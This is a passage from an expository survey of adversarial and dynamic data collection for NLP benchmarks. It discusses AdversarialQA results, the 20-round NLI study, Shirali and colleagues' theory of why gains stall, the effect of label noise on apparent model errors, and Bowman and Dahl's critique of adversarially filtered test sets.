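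The second trial included a smaller version of the same test. The researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each of their training sets and trained again. The table gives F1 scores, and the three middle columns are for the AdversarialQA tests.

| Training data | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | MRQA mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 standard | 85.7 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
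| 2,000 adversarial | 85.0 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| 2,000 standard + 2,000 SQuAD | 88.9 | 49.8 | 28.6 | 22.7 | 56.1 |
| 2,000 adversarial + 2,000 SQuAD | 89.3 | 53.2 | 34.1 | 27.3 | 60.1 |

Models trained on the adversarial set scored 0.7 points lower on SQuAD than models trained on the ordinary set when the training data included no SQuAD questions, and 0.4 points higher when it included some. Both gaps are too small to mean much. The safest conclusion is that the adversarial questions did not lower SQuAD scores once some SQuAD questions were in the training data.

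Adding SQuAD questions also narrowed the advantage of adversarial data on MRQA from 6.8 points to 4.0, because it helped the model trained on ordinary data more than the one trained on adversarial data. More ordinary questions apparently provided some of the benefit of adversarial ones, but not all of it. The model trained on 2,000 adversarial questions alone scored 58.8 on MRQA, while the one trained on twice as many ordinary questions, half of them from SQuAD, scored 56.1.

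On the hardest adversarial tests, by contrast, more ordinary data barely helped. Doubling the standard set by adding SQuAD questions raised the score by 0.3 points on the test written against BERT and by 1.6 on the one written against RoBERTa. Replacing the standard questions with adversarial ones, without enlarging the set, raised both scores by about six points. This is the only result that is fully consistent across the two trials and the AdversarialQA experiments.

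### How far the trial reaches

Both trials used a single round against a fixed target, where drift towards a few question types should be worst. Wallace and colleagues made the same objection and ran twenty rounds to test it.

The training sets were small, and the models were pretrained networks from around 2019 that needed examples to learn the task. A few thousand questions could account for most of their ability to answer questions, and a lopsided set could make them much worse. A current language model can already answer questions, so the same training set would probably help or harm it less. The trials also covered only extractive question answering, where it is easy to count how many answers are dates, names or numbers and to see when that mix shifts.

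## Twenty rounds with a retrained model

Even the projects that retrained their target model stopped after two to four rounds, which Wallace and colleagues argued was too early to judge the method. Each retraining removes some of the model's faults, so the writers have to look for others, and over many rounds the data might cover most of what the task requires. Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds to test this.

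### A task small enough to exhaust

Twenty rounds on the scale of Adversarial NLI would have been very expensive, so Wallace and colleagues made the task smaller. Every premise was one of the same ten paragraphs, and the only labels were "entailed" and "not entailed". Given the invented paragraph about the Harwick ferry, "The council replaced the ferry" is entailed. "The ferry never ran in summer" is not, and neither is "The ferry was green", which the paragraph leaves open.

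Writers produced 550 hypotheses per round, so after 20 rounds they had written 11,000, or 1,100 for each of the ten paragraphs. In the randomized trial, the training set of questions that had fooled BERT was about as large, but its 11,330 questions covered 3,412 passages, or about three questions per passage. Writing 1,100 hypotheses for each of the 10,776 passages in Adversarial NLI would have taken nearly 12 million, at about a dollar each. With only ten paragraphs, writers can come close to using up what there is to say about them, which is what "in the limit" means in the paper's title.

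The experiment had three parallel arms. Writers in the standard arm had no model to fool. In the static arm, they faced the same target model for all 20 rounds, and in the dynamic arm the researchers retrained the target after every round. Comparing the standard and static arms measures the effect of having a model to fool, and comparing the static and dynamic arms measures the effect of retraining it. No earlier multi-round project had both comparisons.

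Experts wrote the test set without a model in the loop, so it did not consist of one model's errors, unlike the tests in Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA. It is still not a sample of ordinary inputs, because experts trying to cover a task thoroughly include constructions that casual writers rarely use. The test may therefore be closer to adversarial hypotheses than to standard ones. People scored 93.2% on it.

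### Behind for four rounds, ahead after twenty

For the first four rounds, models trained on standard data scored highest on the expert test. Then their scores levelled off, while those of models trained on dynamic data kept rising and overtook them. After 20 rounds, the dynamic model reached 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the standard model, which implies that the standard model scored about 79%. Dynamic collection thus closed a little over a third of the gap between the standard model and human accuracy.

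The scores are imprecise because the test set is small. In a public copy of the data, Hugging Face's *dadc-limit-nli*, the test file is about a twelfth the size of each training file, which suggests roughly 600 to 900 hypotheses. With 600 hypotheses, two equally good models would differ by more than about four and a half points in only one of twenty comparisons. The gap of five and a half points is larger than that, so it is probably real, though its exact size is much less certain.

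A simple explanation for the crossover is that some kinds of hypothesis turn up much more often than others. Early on, a model gains most from seeing the ordinary things people claim about a paragraph, and standard writers supply plenty of those. As an invented example, suppose that one ordinary hypothesis in a thousand depends on some rare construction. Twenty standard rounds would then yield about eight usable examples of it. If writers in the dynamic arm discover in one round that the construction fools the model, and use it in 2% of that round's hypotheses, they produce 11 examples, of which perhaps seven pass the checks. After the researchers retrain the model, the trick stops working and the writers look for another. Wallace and colleagues had this mechanism in mind when they argued that different rounds can together cover many of the phenomena that matter for a task.

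The early lead of standard data is consistent with the randomized trial by Kaushik and colleagues. On that trial's standard test questions, RoBERTa answered 74.4% exactly right after training on standard questions and 67.9% after training on the questions that had fooled BERT. That test favoured standard data, since writers without a model produced both the test and the standard training set. But standard data also led in the first rounds of the longer study, whose test did not have this bias.

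The second trial, *Models in the Loop*, fits less well, because 2,000 adversarial questions were enough there to train the better model. In the 20-round study, adversarial data were no better than standard data until each arm had more than about 2,000 hypotheses. Filtering cannot explain the disagreement, because both studies also trained on examples that had failed to fool the target. The tasks, the tests and the strength of the targets all differ, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. The crossover after four rounds in this study therefore can't be used as a general rule for when adversarial collection becomes the better choice.

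It is also unclear whether rounds are the right unit. Adversarial NLI collected over 100,000 training examples in its third round, while four rounds here produced 2,200 hypotheses before checking. Dividing the writing into more rounds gives the target model more chances to change, but later rounds also have more data. The static arm helps separate these effects because its data grew at the same pace as the dynamic arm's, without retraining.

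### Paying twice as much per example

An adversarial example cost roughly twice as much as a standard one, the same ratio as between Adversarial NLI and SNLI examples. Kaushik and colleagues had cited the extra time and money as a reason for caution.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the extra cost was worth paying. A standard example cost 50 cents and an adversarial one a dollar, so $5,500 would pay for either 20 standard rounds or ten dynamic ones. Ten dynamic rounds would probably have beaten 20 standard ones, because the dynamic arm overtook the standard arm well before its tenth round and the standard arm gained little in later rounds. With a budget for only four or five rounds, standard data would have been cheaper and at least as good.

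The price of a usable example depends on how many hypotheses pass the checks, and here the adversarial arms did worse.

| | Standard | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses written | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Passed the checks | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Share that passed | 69.9% | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only baseline | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| ALBERT's accuracy on the expert test | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

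If the doubled price applies to every hypothesis written, a usable dynamic example costs about 2.2 times as much as a usable standard one. The dynamic arm also performed better with a tenth less training data. More than half of the drop in the pass rate appeared as soon as writers had any target to fool, and retraining the target lowered the rate by less than two more points. In AdversarialQA, too, the share of questions other people could answer fell as the target got stronger.

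Even in the standard data, three in ten hypotheses failed the check. A strict check is important over 20 rounds because a mislabelled example from an early round affects every later target model, but the strictness probably excluded more valid hypotheses from the adversarial arms than from the standard arm.

Writing time also depends on the annotators and the texts. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) described writing adversarial questions themselves for a shared task. They compared the costs and success of groups with different numbers of annotators, and considered how a passage's topic affected the difficulty of the work. The twenty-round study used only ten paragraphs, so a few awkward topics could affect its overall cost. However, all three arms worked on the same paragraphs, which makes the relative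 cost more reliable than the absolute cost.

### How much retraining added

Wallace and colleagues found that the dynamic hypotheses were harder than the standard ones and more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure. The added variety partly answers the objection that adversarial writing narrows a dataset. But the drift in the randomized trial was in the mix of question types, and a dataset can become more varied in its words while it covers fewer kinds of question. The expert test checks more directly whether the hypotheses covered what they should, and the dynamic data did better on it.

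The adversarial data also had fewer annotation artifacts. A hypothesis-only baseline scored 75.4% on the standard data, 69.3% on the static data and 69.7% on the dynamic data. The researchers asked writers to balance the two labels, so guessing should give about 50%, and the adversarial arms removed a little under a quarter of the baseline's advantage over guessing. Retraining the model did not improve this measure. Writers facing either a fixed or a retrained model quickly learn that words such as "never" give the answer away, and this may account for most of the improvement. The baseline still had a large advantage after 20 rounds, which does not fit well with the hope of Kiela and colleagues that adversarial writers would eventually expose and repair every bias.

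This baseline is harder to interpret here than for other datasets because each paragraph had around 700 labelled hypotheses after the checks. A classifier trained on 700 labelled statements about the Harwick ferry could learn that the ferry stopped in 2009 without seeing the paragraph. It would then have a good reason to reject a new hypothesis about passengers in 2015, but the score would count this as an artifact. Some of the 75% and 69% may therefore reflect knowledge of the ten paragraphs rather than the writers' habits. This was much less of a problem for SNLI, where each caption had only a few hypotheses.

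To see whether the data helped other models, Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT that uses the same weights in each of its layers. It scored 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data. The three kinds of data ranked in the same order as before, so their usefulness was not limited to the kind of model the writers had attacked. AdversarialQA had led to the same conclusion about questions.

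Dynamic data helped ALBERT less than it helped the main model. Compared with standard data, it reduced ALBERT's errors by 16%, against 26% in the main comparison, and raised accuracy by 2.7 points instead of about 5.5. There are two likely reasons. ALBERT may already have handled some of the cases that the main model needed adversarial examples to learn, since it scored four points higher with standard data alone. Or part of the main model's gain may have come from fixing faults specific to the target model, which ALBERT did not share. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

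The ALBERT results also give the only estimate here of what retraining added on its own. Collecting data meant to fool a fixed model improved ALBERT's score by 1.5 points over standard data, and retraining the target model added another 1.2. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance in a test of this size, although the results fall in the expected order. The case for adversarial over standard collection is therefore stronger than the case for retraining after each round, even though the long study was meant to justify retraining.

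### What ten paragraphs can show

Twenty rounds of adversarial writing neither improved nor damaged the models' ability to judge inferences outside the ten paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues tested them on HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built to catch shortcuts based on word overlap, and on MultiNLI's "mismatched" test set, whose genres do not appear in MultiNLI's training data. On both, the models from all three arms matched the model they had started from.

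The lack of improvement on the other tests is not very surprising, because about 7,000 examples on ten topics are unlikely to change much in a model that can already do the task. But it affects how to interpret the gain on the expert test. The dynamic data may have taught better reasoning, which the expert test was sensitive enough to detect. HANS covers only three shortcuts, and the writers may not have dealt with those. Alternatively, the models may have learned more about the ten paragraphs. Adversarial writers who have used up the obvious statements turn to minor details, and a model trained on their hypotheses can answer more questions about the same texts. It would then do better on an expert's new hypotheses about these paragraphs and no better on anything else, which is the pattern the study found.

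A second expert test, on ten paragraphs that no writer had worked on, could decide between these possibilities. If the dynamic arm kept its lead there, its models had learned something that carries over to new texts. An easier check would be to give the trained models the expert hypotheses without the paragraphs. The higher a model scores this way, the more of its accuracy comes from what it remembers about the texts.

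The small set of paragraphs also puts standard data at a disadvantage. An ordinary project would not ask for 1,100 hypotheses about one paragraph, because writers start repeating one another after the first few dozen. It would move on to a new paragraph, which costs almost nothing. Part of the levelling-off in the standard arm may have come from writers running out of things to say, and a project with thousands of fresh texts might not have seen it so soon. The claim that adversarial data are worth twice the price depends on that levelling-off. It holds best where texts are limited, as for a system that answers questions about one company's contracts or one country's tax rules.

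Because of these limits, the study only partly answers the randomized trial. The trial's main negative finding was that adversarial training data lowered scores on a range of outside datasets. Wallace and colleagues showed that a disadvantage on a test written without a model can disappear and reverse if collection continues long enough, which the trial's single round could not have revealed. So earlier studies stopped too soon to judge new questions about familiar material. This remains unproven for new material, where the long study found no gain, though its design gave little chance of one. The long study did not find losses on HANS and MultiNLI, but the trial's losses also shrank once the original training data were included. The studies also used different tasks, and nobody has run 20 rounds of adversarial collection for question answering.

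Later papers have cited the study both for and against adversarial data collection. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) cites it as evidence that the dynamic method produces more diverse data. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) cite it, along with the randomized trial, as evidence that adversarial collection does not necessarily improve performance or robustness. Their reading fits the outside tests and the first four rounds, but the expert test after round 20 contradicts it.

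Even on the expert test, the accuracy of the model trained on dynamic data was leveling off by round 20, still almost nine points below people. Further rounds might have added little. The result shows that accuracy levels off higher with dynamic data than with standard data, but gives no sign that more rounds would bring it to human level.

### No longer run since

Later in 2022, Shirali and colleagues limited one part of their theory of repeated collection to a small number of rounds, partly because no known empirical study had gone beyond the 20 in this one. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment or run a longer one since. The closest later project is *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, which collected German hate speech over four rounds, with retraining, and compared the rounds at equal amounts of data. In the 20-round study, the adversarial data had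 not yet pulled ahead after four rounds, but the timing may differ between hate speech on many topics and hypotheses about ten paragraphs.

Results from other fields are only loosely related. In the robotics project *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), people disturbed the scene and changed the instructions while recording demonstrations for a robot. A model trained with 20% adversarial data coped better with moved objects and interruptions than one trained with 100% ordinary data, and robustness improved as the share of adversarial data grew. The researchers varied the conditions but did not search for a trained model's errors, so the study is better evidence for using varied data than for using a target model, fixed or retrained.

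Repeating the training half of the 20-round experiment would be cheap. The copy of the data on Hugging Face includes the expert test and all three training sets, with the round of each example marked. Anyone can train a newer model on the first four rounds, the first ten or all of them, and see whether the curves still cross and whether the dynamic data still has an advantage for models much stronger than the one the writers attacked. A current language model may start so close to the human score of 93.2% that the test leaves little room for improvement from any of the three training sets. New rounds of writing against such a model would be much more expensive.

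## Why gains shrink over rounds

In the last rounds of the 20-round study, models in the dynamic arm barely improved, although they still made far more mistakes than people did. Shirali and colleagues showed mathematically that progress in this kind of process can stall after three rounds, even with ideal writers and unlimited data. Mislabelled examples add a separate problem, whose size can be found with a short calculation.

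### The setting

Let D be the distribution of all inputs that matter, each with a correct label, and let D₀ be the data from standard collection, which may contain too few inputs of some kinds. A classifier's error on a distribution is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn from it. Shirali and colleagues assumed that a perfect classifier exists and that model builders can always train a classifier whose error on the current data is at most ε. Each round has three steps.

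1. Model builders train a classifier hₜ on the current data Dₜ.
2. Annotators find the mistakes of hₜ. These follow the distribution Mₜ, which is D restricted to the inputs that hₜ gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix the standard data with all the mistakes found so far, in equal shares, to form Dₜ₊₁.

The second step uses the selection rule from adversarial collection but replaces q, the distribution of what writers produce, with D. Annotators therefore find every kind of mistake in proportion to how common it is, and never mislabel one. Progress can stall even with these idealized annotators, who do much better than real writers.

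The goal is an error on D far below ε, because a 95% accurate classifier may still fail on the rare inputs that matter most. At the end, the organisers combine the classifiers by majority vote, whereas the projects described so far mostly tested a single retrained model.

### Three rounds and a floor

If training is perfect (ε = 0), three rounds are enough. Each new classifier is right on all earlier mistakes, so no two classifiers make the same mistake, and at least two of any three are right on every example.

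A weaker version of this argument works when ε is above zero. Suppose D₀ matches D. The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of all inputs. Its mistakes make up half of the second classifier's data, so the second can be wrong on at most 2ε of them, and likewise on at most 2ε of ordinary inputs. For the third classifier, each of the three parts is a third of the data and the limit is 3ε. The first and second are therefore both wrong on at most 2ε × ε of all inputs, the first and third on at most 3ε × ε, and the second and third on at most 3ε × 2ε. The vote fails only where two classifiers are wrong, so its error is at most

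2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

If D₀ differs from D, the bound becomes 11ε² + 8εd, where d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the pair disagrees on inputs from D₀ and on inputs from D.

Further rounds cannot guarantee much more improvement. For any number of rounds and any weights in the mixing and voting, Shirali and colleagues constructed a distribution and a sequence of classifiers that obey all the rules, yet the classifiers' vote is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of inputs.

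With ε = 5%, Shirali and colleagues' construction needs 3,200 equally common inputs. Every classifier gets 40 of them wrong. One is the same each time, and at first the other 39 are inputs no earlier classifier missed. The annotators report all 40, but the repeated input is only a fortieth of each report. The next classifier can miss it again and still be 97.5% right on every earlier set of mistakes, well within its allowed error. After 40 rounds, each old set is a small enough part of the data that a classifier can get all of it wrong again, which Shirali and colleagues called a form of catastrophic forgetting. The vote is wrong on one input in 3,200, or ε²/8, after three rounds and after 300.

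This is a worst case, and other sequences of classifiers could reach zero error. The two bounds are also far apart. At ε = 5%, the vote's error after three rounds is at most 2.75%, and the floor is 0.03%. Shirali and colleagues called three rounds optimal because both numbers shrink in proportion to ε², even though the first is 88 times the second. The theorems don't rule out steady improvement from round four to round 20.

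The guarantee for a single classifier gets looser because, with equal shares, the standard data make up a smaller part of the mixture each round. The classifier from the third round may be wrong on up to 3ε of ordinary inputs, or 15% in the example. If the organisers kept standard data at half of the mixture, the limit would stay at 2ε in every later round. This agrees with the question answering experiments, in which models lost accuracy on ordinary questions mainly when the training data left out such questions.

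### Nested rounds

Shirali and colleagues also analysed a hierarchical design that runs the three-round procedure three times. Each run ends in a vote. Annotators find the first vote's mistakes, and the second run starts from the standard data plus those mistakes. The third run starts from the standard data plus the mistakes of both earlier votes, and the final answer is the majority of the three votes. Its error is at most 543ε³ + 300ε²d, but in the worst case it is still at least ε³/2, so the design lowers the error floor without removing it.

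The table compares the bounds when D₀ matches D.

| ε | Three rounds, at most (11ε²) | Any number of simple rounds, worst case at least (ε²/8) | Nine nested rounds, at most (543ε³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.125% | 54% |
| 5% | 2.75% | 0.031% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.00125% | 0.054% |

The nested design has the better guarantee only when ε is below about 2%. At 5%, its guarantee is worse than that of a classifier trained once on standard data. Even the three-round bound is useful only when ε is below 1/11 (about 9%), which is roughly RoBERTa's error rate on MultiNLI after training on all of Adversarial NLI. For language tasks of that difficulty, the theory describes a mechanism but gives no numerical predictions.

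The nested design also takes nine rounds instead of three, and the organisers must run them in order because separate teams working at the same time might find the same weaknesses. One more level would take 27 rounds, more than the longest experiment so far. Shirali and colleagues also considered adding each correction directly to the model, as boosting does when it combines weak classifiers into a strong one. In theory this reduces the error to zero, but it either converges too slowly when there are many possible inputs or needs a sum over all of them.

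### Simulated rounds

Shirali and colleagues simulated the rounds without people to see how often bad sequences arise when no one designs them. They trained a small network on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and 50,000 examples from SNLI, and kept only the examples it got right, so that zero error was possible. Then they trained new networks in rounds, each from a fresh random start, giving more weight to examples that earlier networks had got wrong. Averaged over 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the error of the networks' majority vote levelled off above zero.

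They also scored how closely each run resembled the worst case by measuring what share of the mistakes common to two early networks the vote also made. On CIFAR-10, the score after four rounds had a correlation of 0.46 with the vote's error after 25 rounds. The vote's own error after four rounds predicted its final error poorly (correlation 0.18, not statistically significant). On SNLI, the score after six rounds had a correlation of 0.68 with the final error. When early networks share mistakes that the vote cannot correct, later rounds seem to leave those mistakes in place.

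The simulation used tiny networks, and the one for SNLI reached only 61% on test data. Each round only reweighted old examples and added no new ones. The simulation therefore shows that forgetting can limit progress, but not how much new examples from human writers would help.

### Inputs with no right answer

The results change when some labels are noisy. Shirali and colleagues supposed that a share δ of the inputs has random labels, for example because annotators disagree about them, and that δ is larger than ε. Every classifier is wrong on half of these inputs, so they turn up among the mistakes in every round, while training removes most of the others. After one round, their share of the data is at least

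δ/2 + 1 / (2(1 + 2ε/δ)).

If δ is 5% and ε is 1%, at least 38% of the data after one round consists of inputs that nobody can learn. Applying the proof's inequality to each round shows that this share is still above a third after five rounds. A model trained on such data may do unexpectedly badly on inputs that have a right answer.

### Real and false errors

The same thing happens when every input has a right answer but writers sometimes get it wrong. Take a task with two labels. Writers give the wrong label with probability e, the target model answers wrongly with probability r, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. An apparent model error is an example where the model disagrees with the writer. This can happen because the writer is right and the model wrong, with probability r(1 − e), or because the writer is wrong and the model right, with probability e(1 − r). If both are wrong,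 they agree, and nobody notices. The mislabelled share of the apparent errors is therefore

e(1 − r) / (e(1 − r) + r(1 − e)).

The table gives the result for writers who are wrong 5% of the time.

| Model's error rate r | Real errors per 1,000 examples | False errors per 1,000 examples | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285 | 35 | 11% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
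| 2% | 19 | 49 | 72% |

As the model improves, it makes fewer real errors, but the number of false errors, where the writer is wrong and the model is right, barely changes. Once the model is more accurate than the writers, most of its apparent errors are the writers' own mistakes. The apparent error rate never falls below 5%, so a project that didn't check the errors it counted would see progress stop there even if the model became perfect.

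The formula assumes that the writer and the model make mistakes independently, but a confusing passage can mislead both. If their mistakes coincide more often than chance, the mislabelled share is lower than the formula gives while the model makes more mistakes than the writers, and higher once it makes fewer.

Having other people check the labels can greatly reduce the share that are wrong. Suppose two checkers each confirm a correct label 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, and an example survives only if both confirm it. When the model's error rate is 2%, about 15 of the 19 real errors survive, along with an average of 0.5 false errors, so the mislabelled share drops from 72% to 3%. But 1,000 written examples then produce only 16 usable ones, compared with 231 when the model's error rate was 30%. If checkers tend to misread examples in the same ways as writers, and each confirms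 a wrong label half the time, 44% of the surviving examples are still mislabelled.

Hardt's group reports in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that when annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect a single label per benchmark example. This presumably applies to examples chosen without regard to any model's answers. A single label is much riskier when organisers keep an example because a model disagreed with its label.

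It is still sensible to save effort by checking only the apparent errors, because when the model agrees with the writer, the label is wrong only if both made a mistake. With e at 5% and r at 10%, 0.6% of these labels are wrong. Adversarial NLI worked this way. AdversarialQA's training data consisted entirely of unchecked apparent errors, and other people could answer fewer of its questions as the target model got stronger.

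### How many errors the checkers confirmed

Nie and colleagues published error rates for Adversarial NLI before and after checking. Dividing the rate after checking by the rate before gives the share of apparent errors that the checkers confirmed, which was 62% in round 1 and 49% in rounds 2 and 3. It was 47% on the Wikipedia passages of round 3, which are the fairest comparison with the earlier rounds.

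The formula predicts this kind of fall. Between rounds 1 and 2, the verified error rate fell by more than half, while unconfirmed errors fell by only a quarter, from 11.4% to 8.5% of all examples. If unconfirmed errors had stayed at 11.4%, as the formula implies when writers' accuracy is constant, checkers would have confirmed only 42% of reported errors in round 2. The writers may have become more careful, or many of the unconfirmed errors may never have been writers' mistakes.

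Not all unconfirmed examples are wrong. In some, two checkers agreed on a different label, which is good evidence that the writer's label was wrong. In others, the checkers did not agree, and the example may have been ambiguous, or correct but hard to read. A careless checker can also reject a valid example. So 62% and 49% are lower bounds on the share of real errors, provided the checkers rarely confirmed a wrong label.

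The checked examples seem to have been fairly reliable. An expert who reviewed 500 of them from each round flagged 4% in round 1 and 3% in each later round as ambiguous or debatable. Agreement among the writers and the first two checkers slipped slightly, with a Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) of 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 in the three rounds, but there is no sign that false errors built up among the examples that passed.

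As models get stronger, disputed examples make up a larger share of the ones they still get wrong. *Lost in Inference*, a 2024 study of language models on NLI benchmarks, manually examined examples that the largest models had mislabelled and reported at least some ambiguity in every one. A round that targeted such models would collect many similar examples, and paying for more checkers would settle only some of them.

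Models can help check labels, but this is risky in adversarial data collection. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used several language models to flag examples in existing datasets that were probably mislabelled, and removing or relabelling the flagged training examples improved performance by up to 4%. In adversarial collection, however, the target model already disagrees with the label of every apparent error, and a checking model with the same weaknesses would wrongly flag the real errors that the writers were paid to find. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking facts in AI-written research reports, instead keeps auditing and correcting its labels, so early mistakes need not stay in the data.

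### Four causes of shrinking returns

A round can be worth less than the previous one because writers find fewer real errors, more of their submissions are false errors, each confirmed error costs more, or the attacks are so narrow that training on them fixes little else. Most projects observed only the combined effect.

The best evidence that writers find fewer real errors comes from Wallace and colleagues, who tracked how often workers wrote a hypothesis that fooled the model but that other people answered correctly. This rate stayed roughly constant over 20 rounds when the model was fixed, but fell when it was retrained. All arms ran in parallel on the same paragraphs, so the difference cannot easily be explained by writers getting tired or running out of things to say about them. The fall is also evidence against the worst case described by Shirali and colleagues, in which every new classifier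 makes as many mistakes as the one before.

Writers found fewer errors over the rounds, but the final dynamic model still made more than twice as many mistakes as people on the expert test. Either the writers had stopped finding many of the mistakes that experts could find, or training on examples of those mistakes had not fixed them.

False errors matter most before checkers review the hypotheses. In the 20-round study, checkers rejected more adversarial hypotheses than standard ones. Testing the formula would also require knowing how many of the rejected hypotheses had fooled the model, which the published counts do not show. Adversarial NLI published both rates, but changed its target model, passages and pay across rounds.

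When checking is strict, the main effect of false errors is that people must write more examples for each verified error. Adversarial NLI needed 5.5 written examples per verified error in round 1, 12.4 in round 2 and 14.5 on the Wikipedia passages of round 3. The number rises largely because real errors become rarer and checkers reject more of what writers submit. This increase cannot explain why accuracy levelled off in the 20-round study, where every round had the same number of hypotheses, and only determines when another round is no longer worth the money.

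Detecting narrow attacks requires a test that the attack writers did not produce. BERT's small gains from one Adversarial NLI round to the next are consistent with narrow attacks, but those tests contain only examples that a related model got wrong. On the expert test in the 20-round study, the dynamic model significantly outperformed the static one, and the static one outperformed the standard one, so the writers' attacks taught the models something that the expert test also covered. There was no gain on HANS or MultiNLI, which is weak evidence that the attacks were narrow.

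The experiments therefore separate real errors from false ones, and price from accuracy, fairly well, but they cannot show whether the writers ran out of ideas or the model could not learn from the ones they had. The organisers could test this by bringing in new writers, or experts, for a 21st round against the same model. If the new writers fooled it much more often than the regular writers did, the model still had errors that people could find but the regular writers no longer found. If they did no better, new writers would be unlikely to restart progress, and the organisers would do better to change the model or its training.

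## Test sets built to fool a model

When another round of writing no longer improves a model, the examples can still be used to test other models. Unlike training data, which only have to improve a model, a test has to show which of two models is better and by how much. Choosing questions because one particular model failed them can make this harder to measure.

### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed with the organisers of Dynabench that the usual benchmarks had stopped working, but disagreed with them about the remedy. The makers of SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, had to leave out most of the submitted tasks because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowd workers on them. By 2021, newer models had caught up on the eight remaining tasks.

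They started from the premise that if one system clearly outscores another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. They listed four conditions for such a benchmark. It has to cover the full range of language and skills the task involves, with too few artifacts for a model to do well by shortcuts. Its labels have to be right, and it has to be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter. It should also favour models without harmful social biases over equally able models that have them.

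They then argued that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. It is not sufficient because anyone can build a test entirely from the errors of an imperfect model, however good that model is. They thought it unnecessary because better collection methods could make ordinary tests hard enough. For instance, organisers could pay writers a bonus for avoiding overused words, or have experts fill the gaps in crowd-written data.

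Since a set of one model's errors omits what that model already does well, a new model that fails at negation loses almost nothing if the target handled it. In symbols, if f is the target and g is another model, g's accuracy on a test made of f's verified errors is

1 − P(f and g both wrong) / P(f wrong).

This formula leaves out the errors that g makes where f is right. As an invented example, suppose f is wrong on 10% of ordinary inputs. Model B is also wrong on 10%, but independently of f, so both are wrong on 1% of inputs and B scores 90% on the test set. Model C is an improved version of f that is wrong on only 8%, all of them inputs that f also gets wrong, so it scores 20%. C is better on ordinary inputs, but B scores 70 points higher on the test set. Bowman and Dahl feared that developers would respond by making models that differ from the target without being better, for example by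 pretraining them on data the target had never seen.

Finally, Bowman and Dahl argued that adversarial collection doesn't fix the causes of bad benchmarks. Careless labels, ambiguous guidelines and social bias in the text all come from how people write and check examples. Adversarial collection does make it possible to use a much smaller test, because improvements are easier to detect when the test is hard. Going from 80% to 81% removes the same share of errors as going from 98% to 98.1%, but detecting the second improvement takes about a hundred times as many examples. Bowman and Dahl accepted that the alternative to adversarial collection is expensive, estimating that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

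### How advocates can answer

Bowman and Dahl treated Dynabench as a form of adversarial filtering, but their point about coverage fits filtering an existing dataset better than it fits writing new examples. Writers also add examples, and if the target model handles negation well, they have a reason to invent new kinds of attack. New kinds of attack matter because nobody has a full list of the skills a task requires, and Bowman and Dahl knew of no simple way to check whether a benchmark covers them. Kiela and colleagues also wanted tests on every round and on good fixed test sets, so they never proposed relying on one model's errors alone.

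Advocates can also compare models by how hard they are to fool. If writers attack each model separately, every model faces attacks on its own weaknesses, and none gains an advantage by differing from an earlier target. Bowman and Dahl accepted this use and thought that regular competitions of this kind, alongside a conventional benchmark, could be part of a healthy system of evaluation. The remaining dispute is over using a fixed set of one model's errors to rank other models, which is how researchers usually use Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA.

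### Eighteen filters for the same test

Bowman then helped to test the objection by experiment. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, built many versions of the same test sets, each with a different model as the filter. They used AFLite for this because it needs no new writing, so they could rerun it with any model. AFLite normally filters a whole dataset before anyone splits it into training and test data. They changed it so that the test examples never influence the filter:

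1. Train the filtering model on a small part of the training data, and use it to turn each remaining training example and each test example into a list of numbers.
2. Draw 64 random samples of the training examples and train a simple classifier on each, using only those numbers.
3. Let the classifiers predict the labels of the test examples, and of the training examples they have not seen.
4. Delete every test example that at least three quarters of the classifiers got right, along with a limited number of the easiest training examples.
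5. Repeat with the examples that are left, until too few easy training examples remain.

They ran this with 18 pretrained models as filters, from a small model pretrained on a million words to several versions of DeBERTa, which was one of the strongest models of its kind at the time. The four tasks were SNLI, MultiNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They tested all 18 models on every filtered set, after training each one separately on the full training data.

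Stronger filters made the tests harder for almost all the models. On the full MultiNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After the test was filtered with the large DeBERTa v3 model, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. On the two common-sense tasks, most models stayed well above chance even with the strongest filters.

The models' ranking changed with the filter, most of all on SNLI and MultiNLI. Phang and colleagues pointed out that some of this may be noise, because the strongest filters left all the MultiNLI scores within a range of about ten points, where a few more right answers can move a model several places. Noise does not explain why all but the weakest models, which had no room to fall, dropped several places on tests filtered by their own pretrained versions. No model rose on those tests.

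Stronger filters also kept more of the examples that people disagree on. Five people labeled each example in the two inference tests, and the table shows how often they chose the majority label.

| Filtering model | Its accuracy on the full MultiNLI test | Agreement on what is left of MultiNLI | Agreement on what is left of SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
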